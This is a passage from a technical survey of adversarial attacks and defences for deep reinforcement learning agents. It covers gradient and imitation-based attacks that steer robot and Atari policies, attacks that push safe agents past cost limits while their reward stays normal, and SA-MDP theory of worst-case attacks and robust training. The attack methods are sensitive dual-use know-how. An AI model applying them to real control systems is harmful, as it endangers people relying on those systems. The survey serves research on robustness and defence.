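| Power grid has a blackout | non-renewable supply, 1 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

Applying FGSM to all inputs is very effective at causing collisions and blackouts, since any serious disruption is enough. It never achieves the goal in the first row, which is for the taxi to drive around forever with its second passenger. To do that, the taxi must complete the first job, pick up the next passenger and keep refuelling, and an attack that spoils every decision prevents this.

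The second row is a narrow proof of safety, showing that no perturbation of that flag within the budget can produce that behaviour. Such exact answers are possible only for small models, because the checker must store every state and transition and runs out of memory on larger ones. Gross and colleagues also retrained the taxi agent using attacks on the "done" flag. The flag's impact fell from 0.19 to zero, but the impact of every other input rose to 1.

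### Learning from demonstrations of the target behaviour

The attacks so far need the victim's weights, or at least close substitutes for them. Yamabe and colleagues replaced this access with recordings of the behaviour the attacker wants. An attacker network $\nu$ reads the true observation $s$ and outputs a false one, $\hat s$, within the budget. From the attacker's side, the victim is just part of the environment, whose next state follows from $\hat s$ with probability

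$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

The attacker can therefore learn by trial and error how false observations change the victim's behaviour, without computing a gradient through $\pi$. Its reward comes from a third network, the discriminator $D$, which is trained to distinguish the victim's behaviour under attack from the recordings. $D(s,a)$ is close to 1 for behaviour that resembles the victim's and close to 0 for behaviour that resembles the recordings, and the attacker receives a reward of $-\log D(s,a)$. As the victim's behaviour becomes more like the recordings, the discriminator becomes less accurate. In a version for attackers who can't see the victim's actions, the discriminator compares pairs of successive states instead.

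They tested this Behaviour Imitation Attack on simulated robot arms from the Meta-World benchmark. Each arm had learned one task, such as opening a window, and the attacker wanted it to do the opposite. The attacker could change each reading by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives the share of 50 episodes in which the arm completed the attacker's task. The PGD attacker has the victim's weights and pushes each of the victim's actions towards the one the target policy would take. The reward-trained attacker works like the imitation attacker but receives the reward function of the attacker's task.

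| Attacker's task | Noise | PGD | Reward-trained | Imitation, actions visible | Imitation, actions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 0% | 8% | 100% | 72% | 74% |
| Open window | 0% | 8% | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Close drawer | 22% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Close faucet | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| Open faucet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 8% |
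| Press handle | 2% | 16% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pull handle | 0% | 6% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Lock door | 0% | 4% | 46% | 50% | 42% |
| Unlock door | 0% | 0% | 68% | 64% | 62% |

Averaged over the ten tasks, imitation succeeded in 58 per cent of episodes when the attacker could see the victim's actions, the same rate as the reward-trained attacker. PGD succeeded in 11 per cent. Hiding the victim's actions lowered imitation's success rate by only three percentage points. Yamabe and colleagues used 20 recorded episodes, but four worked about as well. They call the version with hidden actions "no-box", but the attacker still has to run the victim in the environment, feed it false observations and watch the results throughout training, which took about six hours on one H100 graphics processor.

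The attack depends on short observations. In MiniGrid, a simple maze game, the victims were again deliberately mediocre agents. When the victim received its position as coordinates, the attack raised its average score from 0.44 to 0.94, against a target of 0.96. When it received an image, with a budget of three brightness steps, the score rose only from 0.37 to 0.48. An attacker with the victim's weights reached 0.92 on the same images, so the victim could be steered. Learning to output a whole image by trial and error was too hard.

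*SEBA* (2025) steers image-based victims without access to their weights, but its goal is only to keep one component of the action within a chosen range, which is simpler. It measures success separately at each step, which, given CopyCAT's 85 per cent result, is weak evidence of control over a whole episode.

Robust training against return-lowering attacks gave little protection. The best attack earned 4,505 points in the attacker's task on an undefended window-opening arm, and still earned 4,270 on an arm that had trained against a learned attacker. A defender can't train against the right attack without knowing the attacker's goal. Penalising the policy for reacting to small changes in its observations doesn't require that knowledge, and it cut the attacker's score to about 480. Yamabe and colleagues applied this penalty most strongly to the early steps of an episode, where their analysis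 puts the greatest risk, and arms trained this way did their own tasks 28 per cent better on average than arms with a uniform penalty. But the drawer-opening arm remained fully vulnerable to attack.

### What the attacker can and cannot induce

For a victim that always takes its highest-rated action, the actions within the attacker's reach in state $s$ are

$$A_\epsilon(s)=\Big\{\arg\max_a \pi(a\mid s+\delta)\ :\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon\Big\}.$$

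An attacker can lower the return by inducing a harmful action in only a few states, but to steer the agent it must be able to induce every action along a path to the goal. CopyCAT's results suggest that for DQN agents on Atari, with a budget of ten brightness steps, an attacker can induce practically any action almost all the time. On the robot arms, however, PGD often found no perturbation that brought the arm's action close to the target's, even with access to the victim's weights.

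This also explains how the imitation attacker could beat PGD with less access. PGD tries to induce the target policy's action at every step, which achieves nothing when that action is unreachable. A trained attacker can instead induce a reachable action that leads back to the desired behaviour later. This doesn't help if no sequence of reachable actions produces that behaviour. None of the attacks ever opened the drawer, and Yamabe and colleagues attribute such failures to the target behaviour differing too much from the victim's own.

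Imitating a better policy strengthens the attack only if the victim can follow that policy. In the window-closing task, imitating policies that scored 803, 3,389 and 4,543 points gave attack scores of 777, 3,298 and 3,962. In the window-opening task, imitating policies that scored 461, 2,076 and 4,508 points gave only 358, 585 and 566. At small budgets, the same attack succeeded completely in some episodes and failed completely in others, depending on the starting position.

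The second limit is the length of the path. If each forced action succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, a 40-step plan goes through without a miss with probability $q^{40}$, which is 67 per cent for $q=0.99$ and 13 per cent for $q=0.95$. Forecasts degrade in a similar way. Suppose a prediction network adds an error of at most $\eta$ at each step and multiplies the existing error by up to $L$. After $H$ steps the error can be as large as

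$$\eta\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=\eta\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

For $L=1.1$, this is $16\eta$ after 10 steps and $443\eta$ after 40. Replanning from the true state at every step, as in the enchanting attack, clears the accumulated error, but it can't help if the target has become unreachable.

*Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) describes the same difficulty for robots with diffusion policies, which generate a short series of movements at a time by gradually removing noise from random numbers. An obvious way to steer such a robot is unreliable. It computes the movements the policy would make if its goal were elsewhere, then perturbs the real observation until the policy produces them. These reference movements may be wrong if the policy never saw such a goal in training. Even when they are right, small deviations add up from one series to the next, until the reference movements no longer fit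 the robot's actual position.

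## 2018 to 2020: continuous control and the choice of what to maximise

An attacker on an Atari agent tries to replace the preferred action with another from a short list. The walker's actions are six continuous torques, so the attacker has to work out which changes to them do harm. Short observations also make the choice of objective more important. In the linear account, a perturbation aligned with the gradient is at most $\sqrt{17}\approx 4$ times as strong as one with random signs on the walker, compared with 168 times in Pong.

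### Following the victim's critic

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, define the worst action in a state as the one with the lowest Q-value. Against a victim with discrete actions, their attacker raises the probability of that action, whereas MinBest only lowers the probability of the best one. Their continuous-control victims used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single exact action and whose critic estimates the Q-value of any action. The attacker's goal is then

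$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} Q\big(s,\pi(s+\delta)\big).$$

The critic receives the true state $s$, and only the action depends on the false observation. Later papers often call this attack MinQ.

The attacker computes one gradient, tries several random step lengths along it, and keeps the candidate whose action has the lowest Q-value in the true state. A simpler version skips the gradient and tries random perturbations. On two small tasks with discrete actions, cart-pole and mountain car, the gradient version did the most damage. Random sampling did less, but still more than Huang and colleagues' attack or a version that followed the gradient for the same number of steps without comparing candidates. Checking candidates against the Q-values therefore seems to have mattered more than the gradient, at least on tasks with so few inputs (four in cart-pole and two in mountain car).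 Pattanaik and colleagues used the robots Hopper and HalfCheetah only to train agents that cope with changes in mass or friction, so this comparison doesn't show how well the attack works when the actions are torques.

Zhang and colleagues found a mistake in the gradient. It was computed as if the false observation were also the true state, so it pointed partly towards observations of bad situations. For example, a false observation of a fall has a low Q-value, but the policy's response to it may do little harm to a walker that is standing upright. Zhang and colleagues kept the true state $s$ fixed, took repeated gradient steps, and found that this worked better.

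PPO's critic estimates only the value of a state, $V(s)$, and not that of an action, so an attacker who minimises $V(s+\delta)$ is again looking for observations of bad situations. Against a PPO walker, this attack lowered the average return only from 4,620 to 4,589, a smaller drop than random noise caused.

### The largest change of action

Zhang and colleagues' maximal action difference attack (MAD) uses no critic. It looks for the observation that changes the victim's distribution over actions the most. For a policy that draws its torques from a bell curve with centre $\mu(s)$ and a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the objective is

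$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \big(\mu(s)-\mu(s+\delta)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(s)-\mu(s+\delta)\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to torques that the policy normally varies only slightly. At $\delta=0$ the objective is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and ordinary PGD would never leave the starting point. MAD therefore adds random noise to each gradient step.

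The largest change to the victim's action is not always the most harmful. Suppose a robot is tipping over and needs a torque of at least 0.2 to recover. The victim chooses 0.3, and perturbations within the budget can change this to any value between 0.1 and 0.8. The table gives invented returns for three of these torques, assuming that the victim acts normally afterwards.

| Torque | Change | True return | Victim's critic's estimate |
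|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 | 950 |
| 0.3 (no attack) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 990 | 850 |

MAD picks 0.8, which wastes some energy and lowers the return by 10 points. The smaller change to 0.1 makes the robot fall and lowers the return by 900. Alongside the attack, Zhang and colleagues prove that the lost return can't exceed a constant times the largest change in the action distribution. A small enough change therefore can't do much harm, but the bound doesn't imply that a large change will.

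The last column shows how the victim's own critic can mislead the attacker. The critic is trained mostly on actions close to the policy's own, so its estimates for other torques may be little better than guesses. Here an attacker who relies on the critic also picks 0.8. Even a critic whose estimate for 0.1 is accurate can have a small bump in its estimates near 0.3, and a gradient computed there would then point the wrong way.

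### A critic trained for the attack

The robust Sarsa attack (RS), from the same paper, trains a new critic for the finished policy. Sarsa is an older learning method named after its data: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The attacker runs the victim, records these five items at each step, and fits a network $Q$ by minimising

$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big(Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2 .$$

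The first sum makes the estimates agree with the rewards that the victim collects. The second penalises the critic if its estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly, within a small set $B(a_i)$ around the recorded action. This smooths out bumps in the critic that would give the attack misleading gradients. The attacker then uses this critic in the corrected MinQ attack. RS doesn't need the critic from training, but the attacker must have the victim's weights and be able to run the victim and see its rewards.

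The table gives Zhang and colleagues' average returns over 50 episodes for three robots controlled by PPO policies. The perturbation budgets apply to normalised readings. The last column shows results for an attack that uses a weighted sum of the RS and MAD objectives.

| Robot | Budget | No attack | Noise | Victim's critic | MAD | RS | RS and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
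| Walker | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

On the walker, MAD did hardly more damage than noise, while RS cut the return by 80 per cent. An evaluation with MAD alone would have made this policy look robust. The smoothing penalty explains much of the difference, since RS without it left returns of 2,225 on the walker and 2,757 on Hopper. On Humanoid, however, RS was stronger without the penalty, cutting the return to 716. The penalty may also smooth out real differences between actions, so the choice of $\lambda$ matters. Zhang and colleagues tried several values and kept the critic that gave the most damaging attack.

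A DDPG agent that balances a pole on a cart shows even more clearly how much the objective matters. Its return was 1,000 without an attack and did not change under the victim's critic, MAD, RS without the penalty, or RS combined with MAD, but RS alone cut it to 92. On the four-legged Ant, the DDPG victim's own critic produced a stronger attack than the RS critic, cutting the return from 1,487 to 187, while RS cut it to 336. None of these objectives was best for every agent, so Zhang and colleagues judge each agent by its lowest return under any of them.

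### Planning with a model of the robot

A critic summarises the future in one number and assumes that the victim acts normally after the current step. Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, instead predict the robot's motion. The attacker first trains a model $f$ that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then plans perturbations through that model. In general form, with a horizon of $T$ steps, the planning problem is

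$$\min_{\delta_t,\dots,\delta_{t+T-1}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{T} c(\hat s_{t+k}),\qquad \hat s_{t+k+1}=f\big(\hat s_{t+k},\,\pi(\hat s_{t+k}+\delta_{t+k})\big),\qquad \hat s_t=s_t .$$

The function $c$ measures how far a state is from one the attacker wants, such as a robot lying on the ground. The attacker doesn't need the victim's reward or critic, but must describe harm in terms of the state. In simulations of a cart-pole, a fish, a walker and a humanoid, this attack was more effective and efficient than attacks without a model at lowering the return and driving the agents into unsafe states.

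The model need not be very accurate. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) extends the approach to teams of agents and trains the model on random actions so that it doesn't overfit to the trained policy's normal behaviour. On an Ant robot with four agents controlling two joints each, the attack was about as strong with a model trained for one pass over 200,000 samples as with a model trained for 100 passes over a million. Rough predictions may be enough to show which direction of movement is harmful, even if they would be too inaccurate to steer the robot to an exact position. Fan and colleagues use a similar model to attack safe controllers, but predict only one step ahead.

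### Raising the safety cost

A lower return is the wrong goal for an attacker who wants a car to crash or break a speed limit. Safe agents, such as the controllers that Fan and colleagues attacked, must also keep their expected safety cost below a limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, use one critic for each quantity, $Q_r$ for reward and $Q_c$ for cost, and define two attacks:

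$$\text{maximum cost: }\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s+\delta)}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],\qquad \text{maximum reward: }\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s+\delta)}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big].$$

An attack can push a safe agent past its cost limit by raising its reward. An optimal safe policy already earns the highest reward possible within that limit, so if an attack makes the agent earn more, its behaviour under attack must exceed the limit. The argument applies only when breaking the rules increases reward, as speeding does for a car rewarded for moving fast. It also assumes that the victim is optimal, since a mediocre agent could earn more without breaking any rule.

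Liu and colleagues tested the attacks on Run and Circle tasks similar to those Fan and colleagues used. The Run tasks reward speed, and the Circle tasks reward following a circle that lies partly outside the safe area. Each cell gives the average reward per episode, followed by the average cost per episode. "Selective MAD" applies MAD only in states where the expected cost is high.

| Task | Budget | No attack | Selective MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
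|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 561 / 0.2 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 346 / 0 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 703 / 1.3 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 447 / 1.3 | 407 / 22 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 707 / 4.6 | 635 / 29 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 187 / 4.5 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

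In Car-Run, the attacked car broke the rules for much of the episode while its reward rose by 11 per cent. An operator who watched only the reward would have thought the car was doing better than usual. Ordinary MAD lowered the reward but did not reliably raise the cost, and in Car-Circle it raised the cost less than random noise did. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent performing badly may stay away from danger, since a slow car can't exceed the speed limit.

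The maximum-reward attack did less well in the Circle tasks. In Drone-Circle it was meant to raise the reward but cut it from 707 to 122, and it caused fewer violations than selective MAD. Errors in the reward critic may be the cause, as in the torque example. The attack is therefore well hidden in some tasks and easy to notice in others. Even where it works, an operator who monitors violations directly will notice it.

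Training against these attacks helped. In Car-Run, agents trained under either attack had an average cost below 0.1 when attacked, and their reward without an attack fell from 561 to about 500. In Drone-Circle, the same training cut the reward by about half or more. Penalising agents for reacting to small observation changes protected them much less, and in Ant-Run it made no difference. Fan and colleagues found that the penalty protected agents more than training against attacks did. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues tested their agents against the same kinds of attack they had used in training.

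### Safe teams

In a team, the agents whose observations are intact can compensate for a misled teammate. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the attack. The attacker perturbs the observations of $m$ randomly chosen agents and has the weights and critics of the whole team. It first selects target actions $a_M$ for the misled agents by solving

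$$\max_{a_M}\ \min_{\nu}\ Q\big(s,\,a_M,\,a_U+\nu\big),$$

where $a_U$ are the other agents' normal actions and $\nu$ is a limited correction to them. The result is a set of actions that should remain harmful even if the teammates respond well. PGD then finds perturbations that bring each misled agent's action close to its target. As in Liu and colleagues' attacks, $Q$ can be the cost critic or the reward critic.

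The main test used six agents that together control simulated robot hands, trained with four safe methods, at a budget of 0.06. Whether one, two or three agents were misled, one of the two versions always caused the highest cost. For one victim team with three misled agents, the cost rose from 0 to 21.4 while the reward rose from 619 to 627. Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attack reached 18.6, and MAD and random noise caused no violations. The gap between 21.4 and 18.6 is small relative to the costs' standard deviations, which were more than 9.

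Against another team, random noise on three agents raised the cost almost as much as the new attack did (128.8 versus 129.8). The attack's advantage there was that it also raised the reward slightly, from 526 to 538, whereas noise lowered it to 497.

Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the added cost of one attacked step, which grows with $m^2\epsilon$. They infer that misleading more agents may do more harm than enlarging each perturbation. An upper limit can't establish this, and the measured costs grew more slowly than the limit. Against that second team, the cost-critic version added about 40, 60 and 64 to the normal cost with one, two and three misled agents. As a defence, Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the critic's predicted safety cost with the actual cost, which could expose an attack even while the reward looks normal.

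## From 2020: the worst-case attack as a decision problem

The attacks on continuous control each rely on a guess about what will hurt the victim most, and none did the most damage to every agent. In *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Russo and Proutiere (2019) had already objected that existing attacks were heuristics built on methods for fooling classifiers, and looked for optimal attacks instead. Eight months later, Zhang and colleagues introduced the SA-MDP, a model that most later theory uses. They showed that a worst attack on a fixed policy exists and how to compute it for small problems.

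### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that depend only on the current state and action, rewards $R(s,a,s')$, and a discount $\gamma<1$ on later rewards. An SA-MDP adds a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may present in each state $s$. For example, with a per-pixel budget, $B(s)$ contains every observation that differs from $s$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that picks one observation $\nu(s)$ from this set. The victim acts on $\nu(s)$, but the transition and reward still depend on the true state $s$.

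Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker's choice depends only on the current state. This fits most gradient attacks, because the victim's weights don't change, so the same state leads to the same perturbation. If the attacker has a limited number of attacks, the state must also include the number remaining. When the attacker can't rewrite the screens an Atari agent has stored, the state must include the screens it has already altered.

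### The attacker's own decision problem

The central result follows from looking at the loop from the attacker's side. A victim whose policy never changes is simply part of the attacker's environment, as in the imitation attack on robot arms. In the true state $s$, the attacker chooses a false observation $\hat s$. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) gives the resulting transition probabilities and rewards in compact form:

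$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \hat r(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,R(s,a),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the average reward for action $a$ in state $s$. This is again an ordinary MDP. Its actions are false observations, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. To keep the attacker within the budget, Zhang and colleagues give any observation outside $B(s)$ a penalty so large that an optimal attacker never chooses it.

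Standard results about MDPs now apply to the attacker. Under mild conditions, which every finite problem meets, there is an optimal attack that needs no randomness or memory and is the worst possible from every starting state. The attacker can search for it by trial and error without knowing the victim's weights, which is the idea behind SA-RL.

### Computing the worst case

Let $V(s)$ be an estimate of the return the victim can still expect from state $s$ under attack. The Bellman operator $\mathcal L$ improves this estimate by looking one step ahead:

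$$(\mathcal L V)(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

For each permitted observation, the formula averages over the victim's possible actions and their results. It then takes the lowest of these averages. Each update multiplies the largest error in $V$ by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to the victim's worst-case value from any starting guess.

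Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 for moving out of state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The best policy without an attacker moves in state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3. It earns 1 at every step, so with $\gamma=0.99$ every state has the value $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The attacker may report any state as any other.

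The first update starts from these values of 100. In state 1, if the attacker reports the truth, the agent moves, which gives $1+0.99\times100=100$. If the attacker reports state 2, the agent stays, which gives $0+0.99\times100=99$. The minimum is 99. In states 2 and 3, the attacker reports state 1, the agent moves when it should stay, and the minimum is again 99. The next update gives $0.99\times99=98.01$ in every state, and after $n$ updates the value is $100\times0.99^n$. It falls to about 37 after 100 updates and approaches zero, the correct value, because the attacker can make the agent choose wrongly at every step.

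The first of these updates is the same as the MinQ attack with a perfect critic, because both assume that the victim acts normally from the next step on. Each further update adds one more attacked step. MinQ would therefore estimate the damage in this example at 1 point, although a continued attack removes all 100. MinQ still finds the best false observations here, but in general an attacker may have to do slightly less damage now to bring the victim into a state where later perturbations do more harm.

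### A perfect policy driven into traps

None of this involves a neural network. Russo and Proutiere likewise noted in their 2021 presentation of the work that the idea behind adversarial examples isn't necessarily restricted to deep learning, since the aim is to find the perturbation that minimises some measure of performance.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in a small maze. The agent earns 1 for reaching a target, which ends the game, and −1 whenever it enters a trap. Its policy is a table with one action for each cell, computed exactly, and without an attacker it reaches the target easily. The attacker may report one of the four neighbouring cells instead of the true one. Under the optimal attack, the agent repeatedly walks into a trap and never reaches the target. The paper reports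 the agent's reward as minus infinity, which must be an undiscounted sum, because with the paper's discount factor of 0.9 the total could not fall below −10.

Every entry in the agent's table is correct for the cell it describes. The attack makes the agent use the entry for a different cell. If the best action is to go right in one cell and up in the cell next to it, a report that is off by one cell can send the agent into a trap.

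*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) computes a similar attack on a 10 by 10 grid in which some cells contain lava. An episode lasts 20 steps. The agent earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. The attacker can interfere only in two unguarded regions, at the top right and bottom left. The optimal policy scores 3 without an attack and −100 when the attacker gives it false positions. When the attacker instead moves the agent, the score falls only to 0, because an agent that knows where it is can leave a dangerous cell at once.

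In this grid, the agent could avoid the weakness by taking another route, which passes between the two unguarded regions and also scores 3. No attack can affect an agent that takes this route. The original policy was optimal without an attacker, so ordinary training did not favor the safe route.

### Errors of the network and weakness of the policy

Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the maze to separate two causes of failure: the network can extract the wrong features from a slightly altered input, and the policy can have an intrinsic weakness that remains even when feature extraction is perfect.

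To tell them apart, one can ask which action would be right if the false observation were true. In the maze, the agent takes the right action for the reported cell, so the fault lies in relying on the report. In Pong, a change of a thousandth per pixel leaves the same ball and paddle on the screen, so the right action is unchanged, and an agent that picks another one has made a network error. Both faults can occur in the walker. A false joint angle describes a slightly different posture, which may call for a different torque, but the network may also respond far more strongly than that difference justifies.

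The two causes call for different remedies. Penalizing the network for reacting to small input changes makes it smoother, but doesn't teach the agent to choose a safer route or distrust an observation. On the one-legged Hopper, Zhang and colleagues tried increasingly strong penalties, but none matched the worst-case return of agents trained together with a learned attacker. With the strongest penalty, the return without an attack was only 1,436, compared with 3,167 for an ordinary agent. This comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes, because a strong penalty also stops the agent from reacting to real differences between states. For Atari, Zhang and colleagues think network error is probably the main cause, which is consistent with the collapse of DQN agents when pixel brightness changes by a single step.

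### A bound on the lost value

Zhang and colleagues' bound on the lost return, which they proved alongside the MAD attack, measures the change in the victim's behaviour by the total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$. For two distributions over actions, this is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. If $V_\pi$ is the value without an attack and $\tilde V_\pi$ the value under the optimal attack, then

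$$\max_s\big\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big\}\ \le\ 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\ \max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward for one step. The bound is the justification for the smoothness penalty, which reduces the same distance during training.

However, the constant is very large. For $\gamma=0.99$ it is $2\times(1+9{,}900)=19{,}802$ times $R_{\max}$. Any value lies between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$, so no attack could reduce it by more than $200R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ stays below $200/19{,}802$, or about 1 per cent, in every state. The constant is so large because the bound assumes the worst case in two ways. A discount of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of roughly 100 steps, and the bound allows the attack to change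 the action at any of these steps and each change to lower the reward for about 100 further steps.

For a deterministic DQN agent, the distance is either 0 or 1. If an attacker can change the action in even one state, including a state the agent never visits, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless. For a walker that draws its torques from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation, a distance of 0.01 corresponds to shifting the mean by about a fortieth of a standard deviation. In the three-state example, the policy has a distance of 1 and loses 100, while the bound allows a loss of 19,802.

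### Why no single defence is best everywhere

An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every state, and this policy can be deterministic. Zhang and colleagues show that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best from every state. The table gives worst-case values in the three-state example.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
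| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last three policies ignore their observations, so the attacker can't affect them. The other five deterministic policies also choose different actions for different reports, and the attacker can reduce them all to zero. No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss from every state, but always staying does better than the coin toss in states 2 and 3.

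No memoryless policy can combine their advantages. To earn 100 from state 3, the agent must stay whatever the attacker reports, including "state 1". But then it also stays when it really is in state 1, where staying earns nothing. A defender who knows how likely each starting state is can still choose between the policies by their average return. If all three states are equally likely, always staying earns 66.7 on average and the coin toss earns 50.

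Li and colleagues argue that such conflicts are rare in practice. They restrict the attacker to false observations that have the same optimal action as the true state, and prove that the ordinary optimal policy is then the best defence from every state. The maze violates this condition because neighbouring cells often need different actions. For tasks with continuous states and a finite set of actions, they show that the states that violate it lie within $\epsilon$ of a state where two actions are equally good or where the optimal Q-values jump.

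They estimate that this set shrinks like $\epsilon^d$ for observations with $d$ inputs, which would make it negligible. That estimate is too optimistic if the best action varies at all. When the Q-values are continuous, regions with different best actions meet along surfaces where those actions tie, and the set of states near such a surface shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$. A small set can also matter a great deal if the agent often passes through it. A Pong paddle nearly level with the ball, for example, is close to the point where the best action switches from up to down.

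Ordinary training doesn't produce robust agents, even if the ordinary optimal policy is usually robust. Li and colleagues argue that this is because training reduces the average error of the Q-values but not the largest error. They construct a task in which the learned Q-values can be as close to the true ones as desired on average, yet almost every state still has a harmful observation within the attacker's reach. The wrong values can sit in regions too narrow to affect normal play but spaced so densely that one is always nearby. If the largest error is small, only states near a tie between the best actions remain vulnerable.

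This proves that such networks can exist, but it doesn't show that trained networks look like this. However, when Li and colleagues trained DQN agents on an approximation of the largest error, the agents scored almost the same in four Atari games with and without a ten-step PGD attack. This suggests that most of the weakness in those games lies in the network, although PGD is not the optimal attack.

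### What memory adds

A defender can also use the order in which observations arrive. If the attacker's function $\nu$ never changes, the agent faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), where the probability of each observation depends on a hidden state. The best policy for a POMDP generally depends on the whole history of observations and actions, because earlier observations help to identify the hidden state. For instance, an agent that was in a known cell and moved right has reason to doubt an observation that places it two cells to the left.

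For the maze, Zhang and colleagues used a POMDP solver to find a controller with eight internal memory states. It earned close to the perfect reward despite the attack. But it was designed to counter one known attacker, and a new attacker could adapt to it.

Exact solvers can't handle robot control tasks, so the agents in the 2021 paper used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps a running summary of past observations. The table shows the lowest average return across six kinds of attack. "Attacker in training" means the agent and attacker took turns learning.

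| Robot | Ordinary training, no memory | Ordinary training, LSTM | Attacker in training, no memory | Attacker in training, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

Memory alone helped little, and on HalfCheetah the agent with memory did worse. This makes sense because an agent trained only on accurate observations never learns to treat them as unreliable. When training included an attacker, memory improved the result on all four robots. But returns on the walker and HalfCheetah varied so much between episodes that the gain on HalfCheetah in particular may be due to chance.

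### Attacks are easy to compute and defences are hard

McMahan and colleagues study how much computation the attacker and the victim need. They extend the attacker's MDP to cover attacks on states, actions and rewards as well as observations, and divide each time step into four sub-steps, one for each. The attacker can pursue any goal. To make the victim copy a target policy, for example, the attacker receives a reward of 1 each time the victim's action matches the target policy's.

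The optimal attack can then be computed in time polynomial in the size of the problem. This requires a finite number of states, observations and actions, a memoryless victim, and either a finite number of possible rewards or an attacker who doesn't change the rewards. An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the policy can learn the attack from a polynomial number of interactions. The result also covers larger problems if both the environment and the victim's policy have a suitable linear structure. The sub-steps matter here because the formula for $\hat p$ above multiplies the policy by the transition probabilities, and the product of two linear functions is not linear.

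The result also covers a victim that remembers a limited history, but the size of the problem then includes a table with one entry for every possible history, which grows exponentially with the length of the memory. Even without memory, a polynomial in the number of observations is impractical for images. The input of a Pong policy can take $256^{28{,}224}$ values, a number with nearly 68,000 digits. Attacks on image-based victims therefore have to approximate, as SA-RL and PA-AD do.

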